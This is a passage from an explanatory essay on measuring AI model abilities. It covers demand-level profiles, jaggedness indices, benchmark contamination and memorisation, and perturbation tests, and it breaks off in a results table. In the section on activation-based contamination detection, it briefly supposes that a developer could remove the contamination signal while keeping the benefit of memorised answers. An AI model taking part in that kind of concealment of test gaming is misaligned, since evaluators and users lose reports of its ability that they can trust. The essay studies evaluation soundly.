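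The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. At level $l$, a group of $10^l$ people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds. Taken literally, this means about 95% of people can do a level 0 task, 26% a level 1 task, 3% a level 2 task and 0.3% a level 3 task. ADeLe therefore still measures difficulty for people, but separately for each kind of demand.

The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

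To measure one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The ability score is roughly the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with a score of 4 solves about half of these items at level 4. They repeat this for all 18 scales to get the model's profile.

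An ability of this kind depends less on the mix of items than a score does. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the items in its natural science curve right and has an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower its score to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, this estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

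Zhou and colleagues measured the profiles of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested the last. A small reasoning model could therefore beat a much larger one at logic and lose to it on history, and a single score would hide that difference.

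The demand levels also help settle some arguments about whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, for example, got 61.8% on the easy half of a set of olympiad problems and 13.3% on the hard half. More of the hard problems demanded reasoning at level 4, near the limit of the model's ability, where a small rise in difficulty causes a large drop in success. This explains why people who used different tests disagreed about the model. But the model still did better on the easier problems, so its results differ from those of a model that solves hard problems and fails easy ones.

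### Difficulty from novelty, length and guessing

Some things make an item harder or easier without changing how much reasoning or knowledge it demands. ADeLe measures three of them.

*Atypicality* is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. A model may solve a hard but very familiar problem from memory.

*Volume* is based on how long a fully competent person would need to complete the item, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple additions right. If an item contains ten additions and all ten must be correct, the model will pass only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), although the arithmetic is no more advanced. An item can therefore seem to test a difficult skill when it mostly tests whether the model can avoid errors for long enough.

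*Unguessability* is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four equally plausible options. The researchers include it when they predict success, but they don't count it as one of the 18 demands because it doesn't require any ability.

Volume is one explanation for the results in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where models did well on small logic puzzles and failed on larger ones. Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that making them bigger mainly raised their volume, while the reasoning demands stayed moderate. Volume can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle after solving a 31-move Tower of Hanoi. But the river crossing, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, was also rated as requiring an understanding of other minds, because the solver has to keep track of which characters can be left together. That demand might explain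 the failure, and one could test this by giving models other short puzzles that share it.

### How well the profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each language model to estimate the model's chance of success on a new item from the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They measured the program's predictions by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They tested it on new items from the tasks used in training, on new tasks, and on new benchmarks, and also tried giving it less information.

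| Information about each item | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Six of the most useful measures | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

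These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On new benchmarks, the estimates differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. Microsoft's summary reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. That is probably GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

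Atypicality, volume and unguessability by themselves predict a good deal of a model's success. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks contain a lot of difficulty unrelated to what they are meant to measure. But removing all three from the full set of predictors barely makes the predictions worse, because long and unusual items also tend to require more reasoning and knowledge. The predictions therefore don't show how much of a model's success comes from memory or guessing.

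The researchers also tried predicting success with a formula that needs no further training. It computes $\sigma(a_i-d_i)$ for every demand, adds the chance of guessing correctly and takes a mean of the 19 values. With a geometric mean, which one very low value pulls down sharply, the formula had an AUC of 0.738 on the items in the collection. With an ordinary average, which lets high values offset low ones, it had 0.741. A type of mean between these two did best, with 0.757. This fits the idea that abilities partly make up for one another, although the differences are small.

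Even the best of these formulas ranks items better than it estimates probabilities. In the example with four abilities, ignoring guessing, it gives the model a 57% chance of succeeding at the task it should fail. With 18 abilities, the model's strengths could mask a single shortfall even more easily.

A more serious limitation of ADeLe for studying easy failures is that it contains almost no easy items. Only a negligible number have all their demands below level 2, and if the scale is read literally, 97% of people would fail even a level 2 task. The benchmarks come mostly from AI research, where people have little reason to include questions that everyone can answer. The curves at the easy end are therefore mostly extrapolation. They often start below 100% even at level 0, and Zhou and colleagues suggest treating this starting point as a model's basic reliability, independent of any demand.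 Many easy failures would fall in the gap between that starting point and 100%, which the profile doesn't explain.

The method also can't predict failures that depend on wording, because two versions of a question will usually get the same demand levels. ADeLe's first version covers only text, so it can't test whether the models that misjudged the library shelf had a visual weakness. None of the 15 models in the main tests is newer than early 2025. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions worsened most for reasoning models on new benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. They attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, and even fewer of the items would be hard for current models.

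### Evidence for one general ability

The last row of the table is good evidence for the much simpler view that models have one general ability. For that row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and used only that rating. On new benchmarks, the rating improved on guessing by about four fifths as much as all the demands together. If models had unrelated abilities, a single difficulty rating shouldn't work nearly so well.

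People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. Models show a similar pattern across benchmarks. Researchers analyze it with factor analysis, which finds a small number of hidden quantities that account for the correlations between test results. Zhou and colleagues report that Burnell and colleagues found three such factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and that Ilić and Gignac later found one general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the conclusions differed because the studies used different models. If so, the number of factors depends on which models are tested and may change with the next generation.

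Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also assumes a single ability. It treats each benchmark as one big item with a difficulty $D_b$ and a discrimination $\alpha_b$, and expects a model with capability $C_m$ to score

$$\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)).$$

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores of roughly 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, so it can compare models that have taken different tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap. GPT-5's score of 150 is on the general index, while GPT-6 Astra's record of 170 is on the mathematical version. Epoch makes a small concession to the idea of separate abilities by having a mathematical version, which would be unnecessary if mathematics always rose and fell with everything else.

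A general factor is useful for choosing between models. It is much less useful for judging whether a model that solves a hard problem is likely to solve an easy one, because it describes how scores vary together across models. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics and 10%, 20% and 30% on photographs. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains them completely. But every model is much worse on photographs, and the model with the highest mathematics score has the largest gap. Someone who knew only that the scores were perfectly correlated could easily expect that model to be excellent at both.

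The factor also needn't correspond to any single ability inside the models. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children grow. Developers likewise tend to improve many abilities at once when they train a larger model on more and better data. A collection of old and new models will then show a strong general factor, even if the abilities depend little on each other. Correlations among models of the same size and age would be more informative.

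### Whether general capability has a unit

Another objection to a general index is that nobody knows what one point on it means. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that the same model scored 150. The change is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But because the scale can be changed this way, a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 25% more capable than one that scores 120.

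Comparing differences in capability scores is also risky. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability under the formula, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. This follows from the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. Another curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. The order of the models would stay much the same, but the second improvement might no longer be twice as large as the first. Psychologists disagree about the same issue in human tests, and Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who hold that any transformation that preserves the order of abilities is equally valid.

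Ranking models on each ability is enough to pick the better of two models, or to notice that a model ranks higher in mathematics than in vision. Measuring how uneven a model is takes more than a ranking, because it requires comparing amounts of two different abilities. A model that scores 80% in mathematics and 60% on photographs isn't necessarily better at mathematics, since the photograph test may be harder.

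ADeLe avoids this problem by defining each level by the share of people who can do a task. About a tenth as many people can do a task one level higher, whether it involves chemistry or logic. This unit is meaningful in principle, but in practice GPT-4o assigns the levels from written descriptions, and nobody counts how many people succeed. Another option is to measure how far a model's score is from the human average on each task, relative to how much people's scores vary.

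### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take this second approach. They work at Google DeepMind and want a measure of unevenness that could help users and, among other things, give early warning of risks. For each task $i$, they subtract the human average $\mu_i$ from the model's score $x_i$ and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, $\sigma_i$. The result is a *z-score*:

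$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

They cap z-scores at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The *jaggedness index* $J$ is the standard deviation of the z-scores over $N$ tasks:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that was equally bad at everything would count as perfectly smooth.

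Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles with coloured grids.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
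| z-score, AIME | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z-score, ARC | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost two standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and about one below it on the puzzles. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or $(1.99+1.02)/2\approx1.50$. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a lot on the puzzles, so its performance on the two tasks was more even and its index fell to 0.91.

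Morris and colleagues present these numbers only as an illustration and don't endorse the two tests. That caution is sensible, because the index can change a good deal even if the model stays the same. Adding a third task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 0.49, exactly its average, would lower its index from 1.50 to 1.23. A developer could make a model look smoother by adding several such tasks.

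The index also depends on which people set the baselines. The mathematics baseline comes from a group that Morris and colleagues call expert, while the puzzle baseline comes from people closer to the general public. Suppose that ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would then be about 8, which the cap reduces to 3, and its index would rise to 2.01. Using experts for one baseline and the general public for the other makes the model look more even than it would if both baselines came from the same people.

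Even a perfect model would look uneven on this index. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so the index would be 0.47, only because the tests' maximum scores are at different distances from the human average. This ceiling also affects the comparison between the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 1.8 points left to gain in mathematics, but 59 percentage points on the puzzles. Some of the fall in the index may be because the mathematics test had become too easy to register further progress.

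Very easy tasks cause the opposite problem. When nearly everyone succeeds, people's scores vary little, and dividing by that small variation can produce a very large z-score. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, people averaged 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. If the standard deviation among people were 5 percentage points, Astra's z-score would be about −8. The cap raises this to −3, which is also what a model scoring 78% would get. The index would show that Astra is far below people, but it might not show an improvement from 54% to 75%, which would matter to anyone using the model to look at photographs.

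For most purposes, the list of z-scores is more useful than the index because it at least shows where the weaknesses are. When the tasks, the people and the test ceilings stay the same, the index can help check, for instance, whether a new training method makes a model more uneven.

### Why users need more than the average

Even an accurate average score can mislead someone who uses a model for a particular kind of work. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) models the difference between a benchmark and an organisation's actual tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the underlying problem as pockets of high competence and holes of high error that users find hard to locate in advance.

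The basic mechanism is a matter of weights. Let $\ell_k$ be the average loss from a model's errors on tasks of type $k$. If these tasks make up a share $w_k$ of the benchmark and a share $v_k$ of the organisation's work, then

$$\text{loss in use}-\text{loss on the benchmark}=\sum_k (v_k-w_k)\,\ell_k.$$

A model makes more errors in use when a larger share of an organisation's work consists of tasks it handles badly. Suppose that model A makes errors on 4% of text tasks and 40% of chart tasks, while model B makes errors on 12% of both. On a benchmark with 90% text and 10% charts, model A looks clearly better, with an error rate of 7.6% against 12% for model B. But a company whose work is half charts would get an error rate of 22% from model A and still 12% from model B, so it should choose model B despite its worse benchmark score. A company that never uses charts should choose model A, and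 its error rate would be 4%, lower than on the benchmark.

Gans argues that this effect bears on several decisions that managers usually treat separately, including when to introduce a system, whether to study the organisation's own mix of tasks first, and when to check the outputs. It can also make a narrow repair very valuable. In the example, halving model A's errors on charts would lower its error rate by only 2 percentage points on the benchmark, but by 10 points at the company that uses charts half the time. A developer who looked only at the benchmark might not think the repair worth making.

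Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. This works only if performance is fairly even within each type. GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twice as accurate on clocks as on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and a provider could reasonably group both under "understanding images". The average would be about right for a user with equal amounts of both, but it would greatly overstate the model's accuracy for a user with only photographs.

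## Hard successes that rest on memorised material

A model may get a hard item right because it saw the answer in training. In both scores and ability profiles, that answer still counts as evidence of ability. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can make an item that the model couldn't otherwise solve one of the easiest on the test for that model.

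### From the exact item to the same type of problem

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes this one: James writes a three-page letter to two different friends twice a week, so how many pages does he write a year? The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model's training data could contain the question word for word with its answer, or a paraphrase or translation of it. The data could also contain neither, but include thousands of other problems solved by multiplying a weekly amount by 52.

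Developers often check whether training data contains test items by searching for matching runs of words, which misses paraphrases. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. They therefore put paraphrases in the same category as exact copies.

Practice on the same type of problem is harder to judge. A model that has learned to work out yearly totals from thousands of examples has that ability, but the same practice makes the test misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can reason about an unfamiliar situation. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability being tested. To check for this, they recommend changing names and numbers in the items and reporting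 how much the score drops.

A model can also find an answer when its training data contains no copy of the test item. A secret medical test may draw on published case reports that the model has read. During the test, a model with tools may find the answer on the web or in leftover files. Keeping the items secret prevents only the copying of the items themselves. Angulo and colleagues looked at 41 documents that report or discuss test scores and found that none addressed all the routes to an answer that the team describes.

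### How memory changes the order of difficulty

Let $m$ be the chance that a model has memorised the answer to an item, and $p$ its chance of solving the item otherwise. If it always gets memorised items right, its chance of success is

$$m+(1-m)p.$$

People discuss famous hard problems far more than ordinary easy ones. Solutions to an olympiad problem appear in forums, books and videos, while a question that a teacher wrote for one class may not be online at all. Let $m$ be the chance that the model recalls a memorised solution, and $p$ the chance that it solves the problem when it doesn't. Suppose $m=0.9$ and $p=0.05$ for the olympiad problem, and $m=0$ and $p=0.85$ for the teacher's question. The model then has a 90.5% chance of solving the olympiad problem and an 85% chance of solving the teacher's question. On a new olympiad problem of the same difficulty, with no solution to recall,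 its chance would be 5%.

Memorisation can help with easy items too, since training data also contain huge numbers of simple sums and textbook exercises. It makes a model do better on a hard item than an easy one only when the hard item is well known and the easy one is obscure. People often compare two such items, because they are impressed when a model solves a famous problem and surprised when it fails an obscure easy question.

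### What a success is worth if it may come from memory

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability solves a certain hard item 80% of the time, and a model without it 2% of the time. If memorisation is impossible, one success raises the probability of ability to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.02}=\frac{0.240}{0.254}\approx0.945.$$

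Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the model memorised the answer, whether or not it has the ability. A model with the ability then succeeds 90% of the time ($0.5+0.5\times0.8$) and one without it 51% of the time ($0.5+0.5\times0.02$). The same success raises the probability that the model has the ability only to $0.270/0.627\approx0.43$.

| Chance that the model memorised the answer | Probability of ability after a success | After a failure |
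|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.945 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Even a 10% chance of memorisation makes a success much weaker evidence of ability, because 10% is five times the chance that a model without the ability succeeds some other way. The right-hand column stays the same, because a model that fails has evidently not memorised the answer. A success on a hard item is normally much stronger evidence than a failure, but on a well-known item the failure may be the better evidence.

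More successes are not always stronger evidence of ability. If the model may have memorised each item separately, with a 50% chance each time, five successes out of five raise the probability of ability to 0.88. But test items often leak together, as when someone posts the whole test online. If there is a 50% chance that the model memorised all five answers and otherwise none, the probability of ability is only 0.36 after five successes, compared with 0.43 after one. This is because a leak is more likely to produce a perfect score than a capable model that normally fails a fifth of such items.

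### Writing the test again

The conclusion depends heavily on $m$, but for most models only the developer can search the training data. Other researchers therefore have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, for example by writing new items that closely resemble the old ones and checking whether the model scores lower on them.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared GSM8k with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that people wrote without help from any language model. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People given 15 minutes got through an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, succeeded 21.83% of the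 time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two language models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy (rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

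The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy on the new problems. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. Even models that had memorised some material could often solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of them.

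GSM1k is therefore evidence that memorisation can inflate a score without explaining most of it. However, its items are easy. Checking hard successes in the same way would require new versions of hard tests, and research-level problems are much harder to write and to match in difficulty with old ones. A matched set also can't show whether a model has only learned the type of problem, because the new items are of the same type.

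A newer comparison shows why public and secret questions need to be matched for difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests 28 models on current Australian clinical policy, with 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. Memorisation should have raised scores on the public questions, but the models got 68.3% of those right and 72.0% of the secret ones. Only seven models did better on the public questions. The researchers warn that this is not a test of contamination. The public questions may have been harder, which would hide any benefit from memory.

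### Using items newer than the model

Evaluators can also use dates to check for memorisation. A model can't have memorised an item first published after its *training cutoff*, the date after which its developer added no more data. Evaluators can therefore compare models that could have seen a test with models that couldn't.

This comparison is often impossible. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examines the results of 12 models on 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a cutoff after the benchmark's release, so there was no clean model to compare with. Comparing new models with much older ones wouldn't help much, since the new ones are better for many other reasons. The researchers found a stable effect only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, so that models of similar ability fell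 on both sides of the release date. That effect was about seven times its standard error.

In the paper, contamination raised scores but rarely changed the ranking of models, which makes sense if most models have seen the same items. Someone who only wants to pick the best model can then use the ranking, but it doesn't show whether even that model can do what the hard items require.

Partial contamination is also easy to miss. Suppose a model would get 70% on a 500-item test but has memorised 10% of the items, which raises its score by 3 percentage points. If an evaluator compares this score with the model's score on 500 new, equally difficult items, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points. For the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points. The comparison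 would therefore usually miss the memorisation, even though it could account for every success on the hardest items.

Running the model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats all attempts at one item, including changed versions of it, as a single piece of evidence. Twenty attempts at each of 50 items measure the model's performance on those 50 more precisely, but they don't provide as much evidence as 1,000 different items would.

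A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can also look for signs that test items are more familiar to the model than similar new ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes such a method. It can't work for closed models or for benchmarks without a comparable second set of items. A developer who wanted to hide contamination could remove the signal from the activations and keep the benefit of the memorised answers.

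### Recalling the answers to SWE-bench Verified

What a model writes sometimes shows that it remembers a test item. Evidence of this kind led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark consists of 500 bugs reported in public software projects. The model gets the program and a description of the bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed program passes a set of hidden tests. The human programmers' fixes and the discussions around them are public.

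OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, which involved the Django web framework, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote that this setting may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and included it. Someone who didn't know what the later version contained would have had little chance of passing. This success depended on memory, but GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled Django's release notes rather than the test itself, as a programmer who knew Django well might have done.

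To test whether three models had memorised the tasks themselves, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach as it went. A separate model judged how much new information each reply revealed, and another check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models could recall details of some tasks. Given a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 named the right method and the exact condition the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix from the task's identification number alone.

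This is much more direct evidence than a difference between two scores, but it doesn't show how much of a score came from memory. OpenAI published examples but not the share of the 500 tasks that each model remembered. A model that can recall a fix might also have been able to work it out, and one that can't recite the fix may still have learned something useful from it.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder cases of exposure there when it questioned models in the same way, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated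 that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs it without internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so a model can't look up the answer during the test. These precautions can't remove what the model learned in training. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch, rate its contamination risk as high and describe its tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. Good results on it are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a company's private code.

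### Problems that nobody had solved

Memorisation can't explain every hard success, because a model can't copy a solution that doesn't exist yet. The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a clear example.

The problem concerns tables of numbers. For a table with the rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the *determinant* is $ad-bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad+bc$. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no quick way to calculate the permanent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Anthropic released a proof of this conjecture just before Thanksgiving, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. A computer has checked both proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify.

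The two proofs give different lower limits on the work required, which is some evidence that OpenAI's is not a copy of Anthropic's. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, ignoring constants, the number of operations for a table with $n$ rows is at least about $\exp(\log^{4/3}n)$ in Anthropic's proof and $\exp(\log^{5/4}n)$ in OpenAI's. Anthropic's expression equals $n^{\log^{1/3}n}$, and because the exponent grows with $n$, the work eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$.

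In the calculation above, $m$ is now zero. The chance that a model without the ability produces a correct proof is also far below 2%. If it is one in 10,000, even an evaluator who had started with only a 1% belief in the ability would end up at about 99%. (A problem that people list as open can have a forgotten solution in an old paper, but that is hard to believe of one that experts have studied since the 1970s.)

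These models had been trained on decades of work on the problems they solved. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. (Anthropic has since proved the full Riemann hypothesis.) According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the October paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also build on published methods, and combining them in a way nobody had managed before takes real ability. But the proof is not evidence that the model could do as well in a field with little published work.

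### What 372 results imply about easier problems

The zeta function result was one of many. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of errors. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average amount of computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

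According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which it made progress are roughly 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% are solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. This is an extraordinary result, but someone who saw only a few of the best proofs could easily overestimate the model's chance of solving the next open problem. The failures don't show that the model is incompetent, because no person had solved those problems either.

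A problem's fame may help a model even when there is no solution to memorise. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important. If the 4,000 problems included all of these 500, the model made progress on 18% of them and about 8% of the rest. This may be because mathematicians have published more partial results on famous problems, or because OpenAI used more computing power on them, as it apparently did for the zeta function.

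How much a proof shows about a model's ability to solve easier problems depends on how those problems relate to the proof. A proof of a general theorem also proves its special cases, so success on those is certain. For other problems that use the same steps, the proof is good but less conclusive evidence. Suppose a model fully solves 6% of problems that each need a 500-step proof. If each step has the same independent chance of being right, that chance must be about 99.4%, because $0.06^{1/500}\approx0.994$. At 95% per step, the model would complete a proof less than once in a hundred billion attempts.

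But a model that works for hours can check its steps. If it gets 95% of them right at first, then catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, 99.5% will be right in the end, which gives it an 8% chance of a complete proof. The same model could still get one step in twenty wrong when it answers quickly without checking. The October results are therefore strong evidence that the model can do routine algebra when it has time to check its work, but weaker evidence that its first answer to a simple question will be right.

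The proofs provide hardly any evidence about how the model would do on tasks that share no steps with them. OpenAI published the papers without releasing the model, so outside researchers could examine the proofs but could not test the model on easy questions.

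## Easy failures caused by small changes and misleading details

A model that has solved a problem may fail it after someone changes a number or adds a sentence. A *perturbation* is a change that should leave a problem equally difficult for a competent solver. If accuracy falls after such a change, something other than difficulty must be affecting the model's success. But many changes make the problem somewhat harder, and then even a competent solver would make more mistakes.

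| Change | Example | What a fall in accuracy might mean | Does the difficulty stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | 44 kiwis become 63 | The model memorised the original, or its method works only for some numbers | Usually, unless the arithmetic gets harder |
| An irrelevant sentence | Five of the kiwis were small | The model uses every number it sees | Only roughly, because the solver must now decide what matters |
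| A famous puzzle with one condition changed | A river-crossing puzzle with a boat that holds everyone | The model recalled the usual answer | Often not, and people who know the original may slip too |
| A reworded instruction | "At least 400 words" becomes "no fewer than 400 words" | The model depends on particular phrases | Yes, if the meaning is exactly the same |

### New numbers in old problems

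In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and tried 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the originals. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

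The researchers also thought it revealing that a model's score varied between versions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance could easily produce that much variation. If a model has an 80% chance on each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. (The gap is smaller if some questions are much easier for the model than others.)

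The difference between old and new questions is better supported, though only for some models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a significant difference for 8 of 20 models, when chance would produce about one. With other prompt formats, the difference remained significant for three small models, phi-2, gemma-2b and Phi-3.5-mini, though only barely for Phi-3.5-mini.

Newer models lose very little accuracy when the surface of such problems changes. *TEMPER* (2026) tests problems rewritten in emotional language. Thirteen of fourteen open models did significantly worse on the rewritten GSM8K problems, but GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 lost only 1% to 3%, too little to be statistically significant with 200 to 400 questions.

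### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues' most famous test adds an irrelevant clause to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct total is $44+58+88=190$, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the test, accuracy fell for every model, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing models eight worked versions of the same question without the misleading clause helped some a lot and others hardly at all.

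The researchers suggest that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. A narrower explanation is that the models had learned to use every number in a problem. This habit works well on school problems because they rarely include unnecessary numbers.

Extra details might also make a question harder just by making it longer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a version of the test that controls for this by pairing each misleading clause with a harmless one that contains the same numbers. Any difference in accuracy between the two must then come from how the model interprets the clause. Harmless padding lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they reasoned first, so length can't explain a large fall.

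### When the old method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students alter 279 difficult problems from American school competitions. The students wrote two versions of each problem, one with a simple change that the original method could still handle and one with a hard change that made the method fail. They altered as few words as possible while making sure the answer changed each time.

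| Model | Original problems | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
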